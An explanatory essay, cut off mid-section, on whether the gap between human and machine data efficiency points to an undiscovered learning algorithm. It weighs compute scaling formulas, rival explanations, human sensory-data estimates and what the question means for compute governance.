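# Does human data efficiency show that a much better learning algorithm is waiting to be found?

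## Learning from less data and learning with less computation

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People are very sample-efficient. In his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, where a token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. He estimates that the leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Some writers conclude from gaps of this size that the brain runs a learning algorithm nobody has found yet, and that an AI system using it would need far less data and far less computation. But a method can reduce the need for one without reducing the need for the other.

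### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. In each training step, a language model takes in a stretch of text and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. The training program checks which token did come next and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave the right token a low probability. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, so at a loss of 3.05 the right token has typically received a probability of about 1 in 21. The program then works backwards through the network to compute which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, and makes all those changes at once.

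Training takes many such steps. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained most of their models for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or nearly six passes over their corpus of 22.9 billion tokens.

Developers usually train a model in phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns general structure from a large body of data. In fine-tuning, the developer continues adjusting the same parameters, using a much smaller amount of data from the target task. In-context learning adapts the finished model's output without changing the parameters. A user puts instructions or a few examples into the prompt, and the model responds accordingly.

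A learner's prior is whatever it assumes or favours before learning from the data in question. A network with random parameters has a weak prior, which comes only from its design. A pretrained network starts a new task with a much stronger prior, and so does a person.

### What the two efficiencies measure

A learner is more sample efficient if it needs less data to get from a given starting state of knowledge to a given level of performance on a task. It is more compute efficient if it needs less computation to do this. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

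Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, wrote the two down as mirror-image problems for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from reward. With J for performance, D for data and C for computation, they are:

- maximal sample efficiency: make D as small as possible, subject to J ≥ J₀ and C ≤ C₀
- maximal compute efficiency: make C as small as possible, subject to J ≥ J₀ and D ≤ D₀

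The problems of learning from less data and learning with less computation each include a limit on the other resource. Raising the limit on computation may reduce the minimum amount of data needed, even when the learner's starting knowledge and target stay the same.

Two public contests correspond roughly to the two problems. The Slowrun challenge gives every entrant 100 million tokens of web text, sets no limit on computation, and rewards the lowest loss. The NanoGPT speedrun, from whose code *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) takes its test model, sets the loss in advance and rewards whoever reaches it fastest. (Time on a clock is only a stand-in for FLOP, since it also depends on how well the program uses the hardware.)

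To measure either data efficiency or computational efficiency, we have to specify what the learner already knows at the start. Patel's example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. That count leaves out some 16 years of looking at things and moving about, which at 16 waking hours a day makes over 90,000 hours. Either count can be correct, depending on whether we want to include earlier experience. The same choice arises when a pretrained language model picks up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. We can count only that example, or also the trillions of tokens it was trained on. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and therefore requires any measurement of it to control for both priors and experience.

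A data-efficiency figure depends just as much on the target loss. *q0* (2026) describes how entrants in the Slowrun setting convert a loss into such a figure. They compare it with the best losses that reference models reached on increasing amounts of text: 4.73 at 100 million tokens, 3.88 at 200 million, 3.05 at one billion and 2.97 at 1.4 billion. If a new method reaches a loss of 3.05 with only 100 million tokens, its data efficiency is ten, because the reference models needed a billion. The reference curve is steep at first and then nearly flat, so lowering the loss from 4.73 to 3.88 only doubles the figure, while a drop about a tenth as large, from 3.05 to 2.97, raises it from ten to fourteen.

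Finally, the figure depends on the task. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to train when data are scarce and computation is unlimited. For models trained from scratch on general web text, they estimate that their methods reduce the data needed by a factor of 5.17, extrapolating to models of unlimited size. When they continued training an already pretrained model on mathematical text, closely related techniques reduced the data needed by a factor of 17.5. Saying only that a method is "five times more data-efficient" therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

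### Counting the computation

For language models there is a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training computation in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting the operations for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which works out the changes to the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N, for a total of 6N per token. The rule leaves out some things, including the table that turns tokens into numbers and the part of the work that grows with the length of the text. Researchers also differ slightly on which parameters belong in N. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), for example, counts those in all the linear layers. The approximation is good enough that *ScAn-Bench* (2026)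 still uses the same factor of 6.

For example, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. By the rule, training took 6 × 0.881 billion × 50 billion, or about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Many pairs of N and D require the same amount of computation. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so within limits a developer can use extra parameters to reduce the data needed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed budget of FLOP between the two, and concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion as the budget grows. That division suits a developer with plenty of text and limited computation, but one who is short of text would choose a larger N and a smaller D.

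In C = 6ND, the letter D stands for tokens processed, so a text that goes through the network twice counts twice. For a comparison of sample efficiency it is more useful to let D mean distinct tokens of real data, and to collect everything else the learner does with them in a separate factor k:

C = 6NDk

A learner that processes each token once and does nothing else has k = 1. Repeated passes raise k, and so does ensembling, which means training several networks on the same data and averaging their predictions. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) separately varies the number of distinct tokens (25 to 400 million), parameters (30 to 398 million), passes (mostly 2 to 64) and networks. If N is the size of one network, four networks that each make 16 passes have k = 64. Planning, practice inside a learned simulation of the world, and synthetic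 data (computer-generated text or other material) also count toward k.

Rybkin and colleagues use a quantity similar to k for reinforcement learning, the number of updates the system makes per data point. In their experiments, as this number rose, the data needed to reach a given level of performance fell smoothly towards a minimum. Their formula for computation has a factor of 10 where the one for language modelling has a factor of 6, because their method needs several forward passes for each update.

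k measures what a learner spends and is no guide to what it gets in return. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a fresh one. The worth falls as such tokens pile up, and the total benefit levels off, sooner and at a lower level for larger models. Their totals for training computation omit the cost of writing the paraphrases, on the ground that this can happen outside the training run. The k used here includes it. A saving in computation that depends on leaving such costs out of the sum would not be a saving in the sense that matters for this subject.

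The formula has a simple consequence. Suppose that a new method reaches the same performance with g times less data, and that the product N × k has to grow by a factor h to make this possible. Then

new C = 6 × (Nk × h) × (D / g) = old C × (h / g)

Computation falls only if h is smaller than g. If the two are equal, the new method saves data but uses as much computation as before. If h is larger, the method saves data but uses more computation.

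### Three learners

The following learners are hypothetical. All three start from random parameters and reach the same loss on the same task.

| Learner | N (parameters) | D (tokens of real data) | k | C (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Trades computation for data | 5 billion | 2 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Saves both | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |

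The learner that trades computation for data uses a tenth of the baseline's tokens, but it has five times the parameters and does twenty times as much computation per parameter on each token. Its Nk is therefore 100 times the baseline's, and its training computation is ten times as large. The learner that saves both also uses a tenth of the tokens, but its Nk only doubles, so it uses a fifth of the baseline's computation. This is a joint gain, meaning the same performance from far less data and far less training computation. Both learners have the same D, so the D column alone does not distinguish them.

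Nk can be very large in real experiments. The biggest model in the main comparison by Kim and colleagues had 1.4 billion parameters and made eight passes over 200 million tokens. By the formula, its training took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The same computation could have trained a 330-million-parameter model on one pass over 6.7 billion tokens, at the conventional ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

A claim to save both data and computation also needs a fair baseline. Rybkin and colleagues describe a frontier of the best attainable combinations of data and computation for one algorithm at one level of performance. Along this frontier, using less of one resource requires more of the other, so a learner that uses less of both than a well-tuned baseline must lie beyond the baseline's frontier. But if the baseline was badly tuned and never reached its frontier, ordinary tuning would also save both,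 without a new algorithm.

Stern and colleagues ran into both difficulties with pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on computer-generated patterns, such as correctly nested brackets, before training on language. Adding this phase to training on a fixed 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language helped. But when both methods used the same total FLOP, pre-pretraining never beat training on language alone, even if the language-only run had to repeat its text. They also reproduced a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) that earlier researchers had reported. The gap closed when they drew the starting parameters from a different distribution, which helped both methods but helped the baseline more.

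### What a new algorithmic regime could mean

People who expect a large discovery sometimes speak of a new regime or a new paradigm, and this can mean several things. In many experiments the loss, or the part of it that training can remove, follows a power law:

loss = a × D^(−α)

On logarithmic axes this is a falling straight line. The constant a sets its height and the exponent α its slope.

The most modest change is a better constant, which shifts the line but keeps it parallel to the old one. The new method then saves the same factor of data at every target. Kim and colleagues expect roughly this of their recipe, based on fitted curves in which the saving persists with larger amounts of data.

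A steeper exponent helps more, because the saving in data grows as the target gets harder. Halving the loss takes 1,024 times as much data when α = 0.1, but 32 times as much when α = 0.2. *WEAVE* (2026) gives a small example, although its improvement comes from preparing the training data differently, with the learning algorithm unchanged. Fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on WEAVE's coding tasks raised its score by about 2.6 percentage points with each doubling of the data, compared with 1.6 for tasks prepared more simply. With a quarter of the data, the WEAVE version scored 12.6 per cent, about what the simpler version scored with the full amount, so the saving at that score was at least fourfold. If both trends continued unchanged, the saving would be about tenfold at the score WEAVE reaches with its full data.

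The new learner could instead be on a different curve, one that no choice of a and α would turn into the old one. The curve might have a different mathematical form or level off at a different loss. When Kim and colleagues extrapolated from single networks trained on 200 million tokens, the loss levelled off at 3.43 however large the network became. For an ensemble of 300-million-parameter networks, it levelled off at 3.27 after tuning, a loss that, on these fits, no single network trained their way would reach. Patel means a much larger difference when he writes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

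Each of these changes can appear in the curve against data but not in the curve against computation. For example, a new learner might have the same N as the old one but an exponent of 0.2 against D instead of 0.1. If its k has to grow in proportion to D, its computation grows with the square of D, and its exponent against C is only 0.1. The learner then belongs to a new regime when measured in data, but its curve in FLOP is no steeper than the old one's.

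## The argument that human learning reveals an undiscovered algorithm

Written out in full, the argument from human learning to an undiscovered algorithm has four premises:

1. People reach a given level of competence from far less data than today's AI systems need.
2. The difference does not come from people's priors, from the richness of their sensory data, from the size of the brain, or from extra computation that the brain does on each observation.
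3. The brain's learning needs little computation.
4. The brain learns with one general and fairly simple algorithm, so researchers can find it and run it on computer chips.

The conclusion is that a joint gain is available to an AI system that learns as the brain does.

### What each premise contributes

In the formula new C = old C × (h / g), comparing how much people and models read helps us estimate only g, the saving in data. If people need 1,000 times less data, g might be 1,000 for a system that learned as they do. But h, the growth in Nk, could be 10 or 100,000, so computation could fall or rise a hundredfold. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the brain uses little computation, which is meant to rule out an increase.

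The premise about simplicity concerns how long the algorithm would take to find. If the brain saves both data and computation through thousands of specialised circuits, each of which evolution shaped for its own task, then saving both is possible in principle, but researchers might need many decades to work out how. The algorithm must also need little computation as well as being simple, since a short program can take an enormous amount of computation to run.

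The four explanations that the argument has to exclude would weaken it in different ways. If evolution supplied much of the human advantage in the form of priors, an AI system with the brain's learning rule but random parameters would start without that advantage, and its developers would have to recreate it. If the senses supply a lot of useful data, people's D is larger than a count of words suggests, and the gap to explain is smaller. A very large brain means a large N, and extra computation on each observation means a large k. In both of these cases, people do learn from less data, but they use more computation to do it.

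If the estimate of the brain's total computation is low enough, it doesn't matter how that total divides between N and k. If all of a person's learning, including any mental rehearsal, took less computation than training a language model, then people would be more compute efficient however large their brains are. The premise about computation can therefore support much of the argument without the data comparison.

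### Who defends which part

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the gap is real and answers three of the four rival explanations. He argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained network's parameters, that blind and deaf people become as intelligent as others with less sensory data, and that adding parameters to current models would reduce the data they need only about tenfold. He does not discuss the fourth explanation, extra computation inside the brain, and he does not claim that a learner as data-efficient as a human would need less computation than today's models.

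Patel also doubts that AI companies need human-level sample efficiency to make money. Once a model has learned something, a company can use it in billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can be profitable. He says the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem.

Some of the people who build these models also see a large gap. In 2026, four leaders of Google's Gemini project discussed it in an interview, and one of them said that humans learn a thousand times more efficiently than current language models. The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, attributes the remark to Noam Shazeer, but its speaker labels are unreliable. It attributes a joke about having twins to Oriol Vinyals in one place and to Shazeer in another. The remark about learning may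 have come from another participant, such as Jeff Dean.

The unidentified speaker compared only roughly similar abilities, with the model perhaps slightly better in some areas and worse in others. This matters because the first premise requires equal competence, and some of a model's extra data goes into covering more subjects than any person could study. When another participant objected that evolution has already "pre-trained" people, the reply was that the source code (presumably the genome) is quite small. The speaker said a thousandfold improvement would be wonderful to have, but nobody in the exchange estimated how much computation it would take.

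Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what brains can teach us about future AI, comes closest to defending the whole argument. He guesses that human-level AI will need hardware like one consumer gaming GPU, both to train from scratch and to run at human speed.

In 2025, Byrnes argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which large language models lack, and that companies compensate with vast amounts of computation and engineering. His main evidence is the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Even if the cortex is not like this, he argues, the design of the whole brain must fit in a small genome that also describes the rest of the body, yet people with that same design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have many conflicting theories of how the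 cortex works, and none has led to a simulation with the abilities of a real cortex. Byrnes concludes that an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes also considers the possibility that a brain is like an enormous language model, whose size explains both its abilities and how little data it needs. He grants that this explanation is coherent but thinks it is wrong, because brains keep learning throughout life, use a form of model-based reinforcement learning (learning from reward with the help of a learned predictor of what will happen next), and, in his view, do not learn by true imitation. He adds that the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

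Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same gap but, unlike Byrnes, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level competence in every area, to remain far off. Bouchard's reason is that data efficiency is one of several basic research problems that nobody knows how to solve. Samuel Knoche writes that Bouchard and Byrnes agree that current algorithms are missing something fundamental but disagree about what this means for timelines and risk.

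Bouchard and Byrnes differ less in their forecasts than in their conclusions. Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and declines to guess beyond that, while Byrnes expected in 2025 that the new kind of AI would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. They disagree more about what happens after the discovery. Byrnes expects very little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years between the first impressive results and superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). The gap in data efficiency is little evidence of when a missing idea might be found or how much development it might then need.

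In his essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Knoche rejects this inference. He argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, such as one between a person with decades of experience and a network that starts from random parameters. He expects the rest to be closed by methods that researchers already know in outline, including learned world models, replay of past experience, synthetic data and better continual learning. Most of these save data by using more computation. He therefore disagrees with both Byrnes and Bouchard, and thinks the gap is no reason to expect AGI trained on consumer hardware or to believe that deep learning lacks a major ingredient.

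Knoche accepts parts of the case for a better algorithm. He thinks some improvements save both data and computation, but these easy improvements will run out. He also allows that the core of intelligence may be simple, and that the code to train an AGI might take only a few hundred lines. His main disagreement is about how much computation it would take to run that code. He admits in a comment that he may lack the imagination to see what other algorithms are possible.

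A joint gain might not require an unknown algorithm. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, proposes training extremely large networks on small, diverse and carefully filtered datasets, with a very high learning rate, which makes each change to the parameters large. The hypothesis is that this would produce human-like generalisation and save both data and computation. Only an experiment could show whether it works. If it did, the conclusion of the four-premise argument would be true even though researchers already knew all the methods the proposal combines.

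### Two ways of arguing from the brain

Byrnes's argument from the cortex is an existence proof. Brains are physical systems, and people learn to do science and run companies, so some physical process can learn these things from a lifetime of experience. The argument would hold even if people and language models needed equal amounts of data, because the cortex would still be an example of a system that learns to do everything people do.

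The inference from the gap proposes an unknown algorithm as the best explanation for the difference in data, so it weakens whenever another explanation is as good. The existence proof doesn't have this weakness, but it shows only that human-level learning is possible with everything a person has, including the size of the brain, its inherited wiring and years of teaching by other people. To conclude that such learning would take little computation on chips, we also need an estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP, and we need some reason to believe the algorithm is simple before concluding that researchers could find it soon.

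Byrnes himself drew a similar distinction in a comment on Knoche's essay, which had used Byrnes's diagram about self-driving cars to illustrate the inference from the gap. Byrnes replied that he had been making a different point, namely that AGI does not exist yet. He agreed that comparing a teenager's driving practice with the data of the self-driving company Waymo leaves out the teenager's life experience.

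He then suggested a comparison in which the machine gets life experience too. Any general-purpose learning algorithm known today could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours of practice in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would become a human-level driver this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have done it, since it would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have been doing.

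This is a much better comparison than one between raw mileages, because both learners get similar amounts of data. They still differ in size and computation, so a failure would not necessarily be caused by the algorithm. Knoche sees perhaps a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, an existing system that learns a world model and plans with it, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. He thinks it would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car hardware. Two years is far more than 30 hours, so even this would not fully meet Byrnes's challenge. But cost could be one reason nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes's argument that somebody would have done it works only if the attempt is affordable.

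In the same discussion, Byrnes explained that he expects AGI to need so little computation mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain performs. He also believes that the brain is much more sample efficient than existing deep learning, and he considers this somewhat relevant. A complete explanation of the data gap would therefore weaken his case only slightly. Knoche's essay does not address the more important parts of that case, because it treats the uniformity of the cortex and Byrnes's other neuroscientific premises as outside its scope.

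### When the gap is evidence

A large gap can be strong evidence for an undiscovered algorithm or almost no evidence at all. It depends on how likely we would be to see the same gap if there were no such algorithm. Bayes' rule expresses this as a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the gap if the algorithm exists ÷ probability of the gap if it does not)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that someone is at first 20 per cent confident, or at odds of 1 to 4, that the brain runs a far more data-efficient algorithm than any that researchers know. Suppose also that such an algorithm would have a 0.95 probability of producing a gap as large as the one we see. How much the gap should change that person's confidence then depends on how often the rival explanations (priors, richer data, brain size and extra internal computation) would produce it on their own.

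| How often the rival explanations would produce the gap | Probability of the gap without the algorithm | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 0.05 | 19 | 83% |
| Fairly often | 0.38 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Usually | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |

The gap is the same size in every row. Confidence rises from 20 to 83 per cent if the rival explanations would rarely produce such a gap, but only to 23 per cent if they usually would. Patel reasons as though we were near the top of the table, and Knoche as though we were near the bottom. Both accept that the raw numbers are far apart, so repeating that the gap is enormous does not settle their disagreement.

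The rival explanations can also add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the raw gap is 10,000-fold and that each of the four explanations accounts for a factor of ten. Together they would explain all of it, although none comes close alone. If they accounted for only a factor of 100 between them, another factor of 100 would remain, and that remainder would be the real evidence for a new algorithm. (Multiplying the factors assumes that they don't overlap. In practice they may, since a child's early experience supplies priors and also builds the world model that makes mental rehearsal possible.)

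The gap in data makes an undiscovered algorithm much more probable, but it does not show whether that algorithm would offer a joint gain, saving both data and computation, or would save data by using more computation. Suppose each kind of algorithm starts with half of the initial 20 per cent. Both would produce the same gap, so both have a likelihood of 0.95, and even in the most favourable row of the table each ends up at about 41 per cent.

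An independent estimate of the brain's computation could help distinguish between an algorithm that needs little computation and one that needs a lot. If a low estimate were four times as probable under the low-computation algorithm as under the other, it would shift even odds to four to one in that algorithm's favor. Byrnes is therefore relying on the right kind of evidence, whether or not his estimate is correct.

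### Whether governing compute would work

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the hardware it needs. A government might inspect data centres, restrict sales of advanced chips or require companies to report large training runs. These measures can work as long as training a dangerous system takes so much computation that only a few organisations can do it, and outsiders can find out when they do.

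Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP and that regulators reliably notice any run above 10²⁵. A method that saves data but needs ten times as much computation raises the requirement to 10²⁷ FLOP, which makes the run easier to notice. A method that saves data and also cuts computation fivefold lowers the requirement to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still above the limit. If it cuts computation a hundredfold, the run takes 10²⁴ FLOP and regulators miss it. They could lower the limit, but they would then have to watch many more organisations, and at some point the hardware becomes too common to watch.

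Byrnes expects the requirement to fall that far. He thinks that once researchers have developed the new approach, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train AGI from scratch. A researcher might use ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), a number he considers inexpensive and almost impossible to track. He thinks it would help only a little if governments knew where every giant data centre was and what code it was running.

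He also thinks that restricting large training runs would do little to slow the search for the algorithm, because he expects the important work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results openly. He worries that campaigns against large language models could even help these researchers, who can present their work as a safer alternative. Regulators would have little time to react, since he expects superintelligence to arrive within about two years of a point when the new approach still seems irrelevant to AGI.

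Knoche expects compute governance to stay relevant. He thinks training an AGI will probably take more than 1,000 times the computation the best consumer GPU can provide, whereas Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could be enough. If Knoche is also right that the missing components mostly require computation, researchers will need large computers to combine and test them at scale, which would make the search itself easier to oversee.

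Knoche is much less sure that a trained model would need a data centre to run. Developers have strong economic reasons to train small models on large amounts of data, because small models are cheaper to use. An AGI that needed a data centre to train might therefore fit on a consumer GPU once trained. Controls on training would still limit who could create such a system, but they would not stop someone from running a stolen or published copy at home. He thinks such a copy probably could not improve itself dramatically on the same hardware, because updating its world model, replaying experience and planning would again take a great deal of computation.

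## How much data people and machines learn from

The argument starts from the premise that people become competent with far less data than AI systems need. The size of the difference depends on what we count as data. A person encounters roughly a hundred-thousandth as many words as a large language model trains on, but by age 12 their eyes may have sent their brain more bits than the model's entire training text contains.

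### Words heard and read

Patel gets his 200 million tokens by assuming that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated a range instead. A child surrounded by talk hears around a million words a month, and a child who hears very little gets around 100,000. By the age of 20, that adds up to between 30 million and 200 million words, and someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, limits entrants to 100 million words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) compares that limit to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years.

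Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. Among open models, Knoche lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 at about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 at 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout at 40 trillion. Forty trillion is 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person. Frank counts words. At three quarters of a word per token, his estimates range from about 40 million tokens for the person who hears least to about 530 million for the heaviest reader. The smallest of these training sets, at 14.8 trillion tokens, is about 28,000 times what the heaviest reader meets, and the largest is a million times what the person who hears least meets. The gap would still be very large if the estimates of human exposure were several times too high or too low.

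But these ratios don't account for the model's much wider knowledge. A fairer measure is how much text a model needs to acquire a particular ability that children have. Frank's example is in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task on the spot. Even a child who has heard little language can pick up the rules of a new board game at school, but Frank says that models trained on human-like amounts of text show no in-context learning at all.

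The BabyLM organisers ran into the same limit. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered testing entrants by prompting them, but concluded that robust in-context learning does not emerge from so little data. They cite earlier work which found that induction heads, small circuits that let a network continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times Patel's 200 million, a much smaller gap than 200,000. It is only a lower bound, since continuing a pattern is much simpler than learning a board game, but it suggests that much of the data behind the raw ratio goes towards breadth and polish.

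### What the eyes send to the brain

Children also see, touch and move about, and a count of words leaves all of this out. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made the best-known attempt to put it back in. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, he multiplied the fibres of the two optic nerves by an assumed data rate and by a four-year-old's waking hours:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

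A training set of 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes. On these figures, a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as the model. Extending the calculation to age 12 gives a ratio of about 170.

The 10 bytes per second is the weak point. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured how fast the guinea pig retina sends information. They showed the retina short films of natural motion, 60 to 100 times each, and recorded the electrical spikes of its output cells. Any variation in a cell's response to the same film must be noise. Subtracting that noise from the total variation leaves the information the cell sends about the film. Each cell sent between 6 and 13 bits per second, depending on its type, which comes to 875,000 bits per second for the whole nerve of about 100,000 fibres. A human optic nerve has about ten times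 as many fibres, so it would carry roughly 10 million bits per second.

This estimate applies a rate measured in guinea pigs to people, but the rate in mice is similar. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that the median cell in awake mice sends about 7.5 bits per second. LeCun's figure of 10 bytes per second is 80 bits per second, about eight times the guinea pig rate.

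Knoche redid the calculation with this and several smaller changes. He counts the second eye as adding only 20 per cent, because the two eyes see mostly the same things. He also uses a larger training set and measures text by its information content, at about one bit per character and four characters per token, instead of by its size on disk.

| | LeCun's figures, extended to age 12 | Knoche's correction |
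|---|---|---|
| Information per fibre | 80 bits/s | 10 bits/s |
| Multiplier for two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Waking time | 1.73 × 10⁸ s | 2 × 10⁸ s |
| Visual data | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ bits | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| Training text | 10¹³ tokens at 16 bits | 4 × 10¹³ tokens at 4 bits |
| Text data | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Visual data ÷ text data | about 170 | about 15 |

The two changes to the text estimate cancel exactly, so the ratio falls from 170 to 15 entirely because the estimate for the eye is lower. Knoche also gets a ratio of 4 by counting text at its full 16 bits per token. But that compares the information from the eye with the storage space for text, so 15 is the better comparison.

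### How much of the visual stream is new

Even 15 is probably an overestimate for the eye. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells look at overlapping patches of the scene, so their signals partly repeat each other. They acknowledged this and presented their total as a first estimate. What the eye sees also tends to be similar from one moment to the next. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives the example of sitting in a room looking at a computer screen, where the retina keeps sending millions of bits per second but hardly any of them carry new information.

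Other estimates are far lower. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, puts the flow out of the retina at a million bits per second, of which only 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, look instead at what people can do with the information. A fast typist copying a manuscript produces two words a second, which is 10 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character. They find similar rates for memorising packs of cards and inspecting a Rubik's cube.

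If we apply each rate to Knoche's 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds and compare the total with his 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text, we get very different answers:

| Where we count | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, from Koch and colleagues | 12 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 times as much |
| Output of the retina, from *The restless brain* | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | about the same |
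| Input to the visual cortex, from *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 1/80 |
| Perception and action, from Zheng and Meister | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ | 1/80,000 |

The gap in the bottom row is nearly as large as the original gap in words, but the comparison is lopsided. It includes only what a person can report or act on, but all of the model's text, even text that has no lasting effect on the model.

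People could also learn from sights they never consciously register. Zheng and Meister admit that the most general form of this idea cannot be falsified, but they answer a specific version, that the visual system learns the statistics of natural scenes from millions of images. They use the example of an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. If the kittens' brains fully absorbed the change from edges at all angles to edges within a 40-degree range, they acquired log₂(360/40) bits, or about three. This is a good argument about edges, but it seems much less convincing for learning what faces, tools and letters look like, because describing their appearance surely takes more than a few numbers.

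Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory data up to adulthood comes to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so a model trained on 40 trillion would have had between a hundred and a few thousand times as much. His estimate differs from Knoche's because they use different units. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years of waking life is about 260 a second, which is plausible if one glance amounts to a few hundred tokens, as *Catapulting* suggests an image does. The flow in the optic nerves, converted at four bits per token, would be three million a second. Knoche writes that a child's senses plausibly match or exceed a frontier training set when counted in the tokens a multimodal model would use, but his calculation counts retinal bits, so it doesn't support that claim.

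### Learning without sight or hearing

People born blind or deafblind offer a test that avoids these measurement problems. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. Yet he says that blind and deafblind people are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. His percentages and Knoche's corrected total imply that a deafblind child would receive at most about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by age 12. That is about a thirteenth of the information in the training text, whereas a sighted child receives 15 times as much as the text contains.

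So the volume of visual data cannot be what makes people intelligent. This is the best argument against explaining the gap by sensory data, and it would hold even if all the numbers above were far off. But it has limits. Patel and Byrnes present the abilities of blind and deafblind people as common knowledge and cite no studies. *Catapulting* makes a weaker claim, that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). Also, a child who explores by touch still learns that objects persist, that things fall and that pushing moves them, so the missing 99.5 per cent may largely duplicate what the child can learn from the rest.

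Patel goes further and says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. This may be true of deaf children who are exposed to sign language late. But a deaf child in a signing family sees conversation all day, so their total seems unlikely to be much smaller.

Byrnes adds that if sighted people's visual data counts, so should the images that frontier models train on, which these comparisons usually omit. Including those images would raise the models' total too, though it is unclear by how much.

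### Driving and StarCraft

When people and machines are compared on a single skill, their competence is closer to equal. The best-known example is driving. A teenager needs 20 to 30 hours of practice to learn to drive. If the teenager averages 30 miles per hour, 30 hours is 900 miles. Knoche reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. Waymo's total is about 220,000 times the teenager's distance, and Tesla's is about 11 million times.

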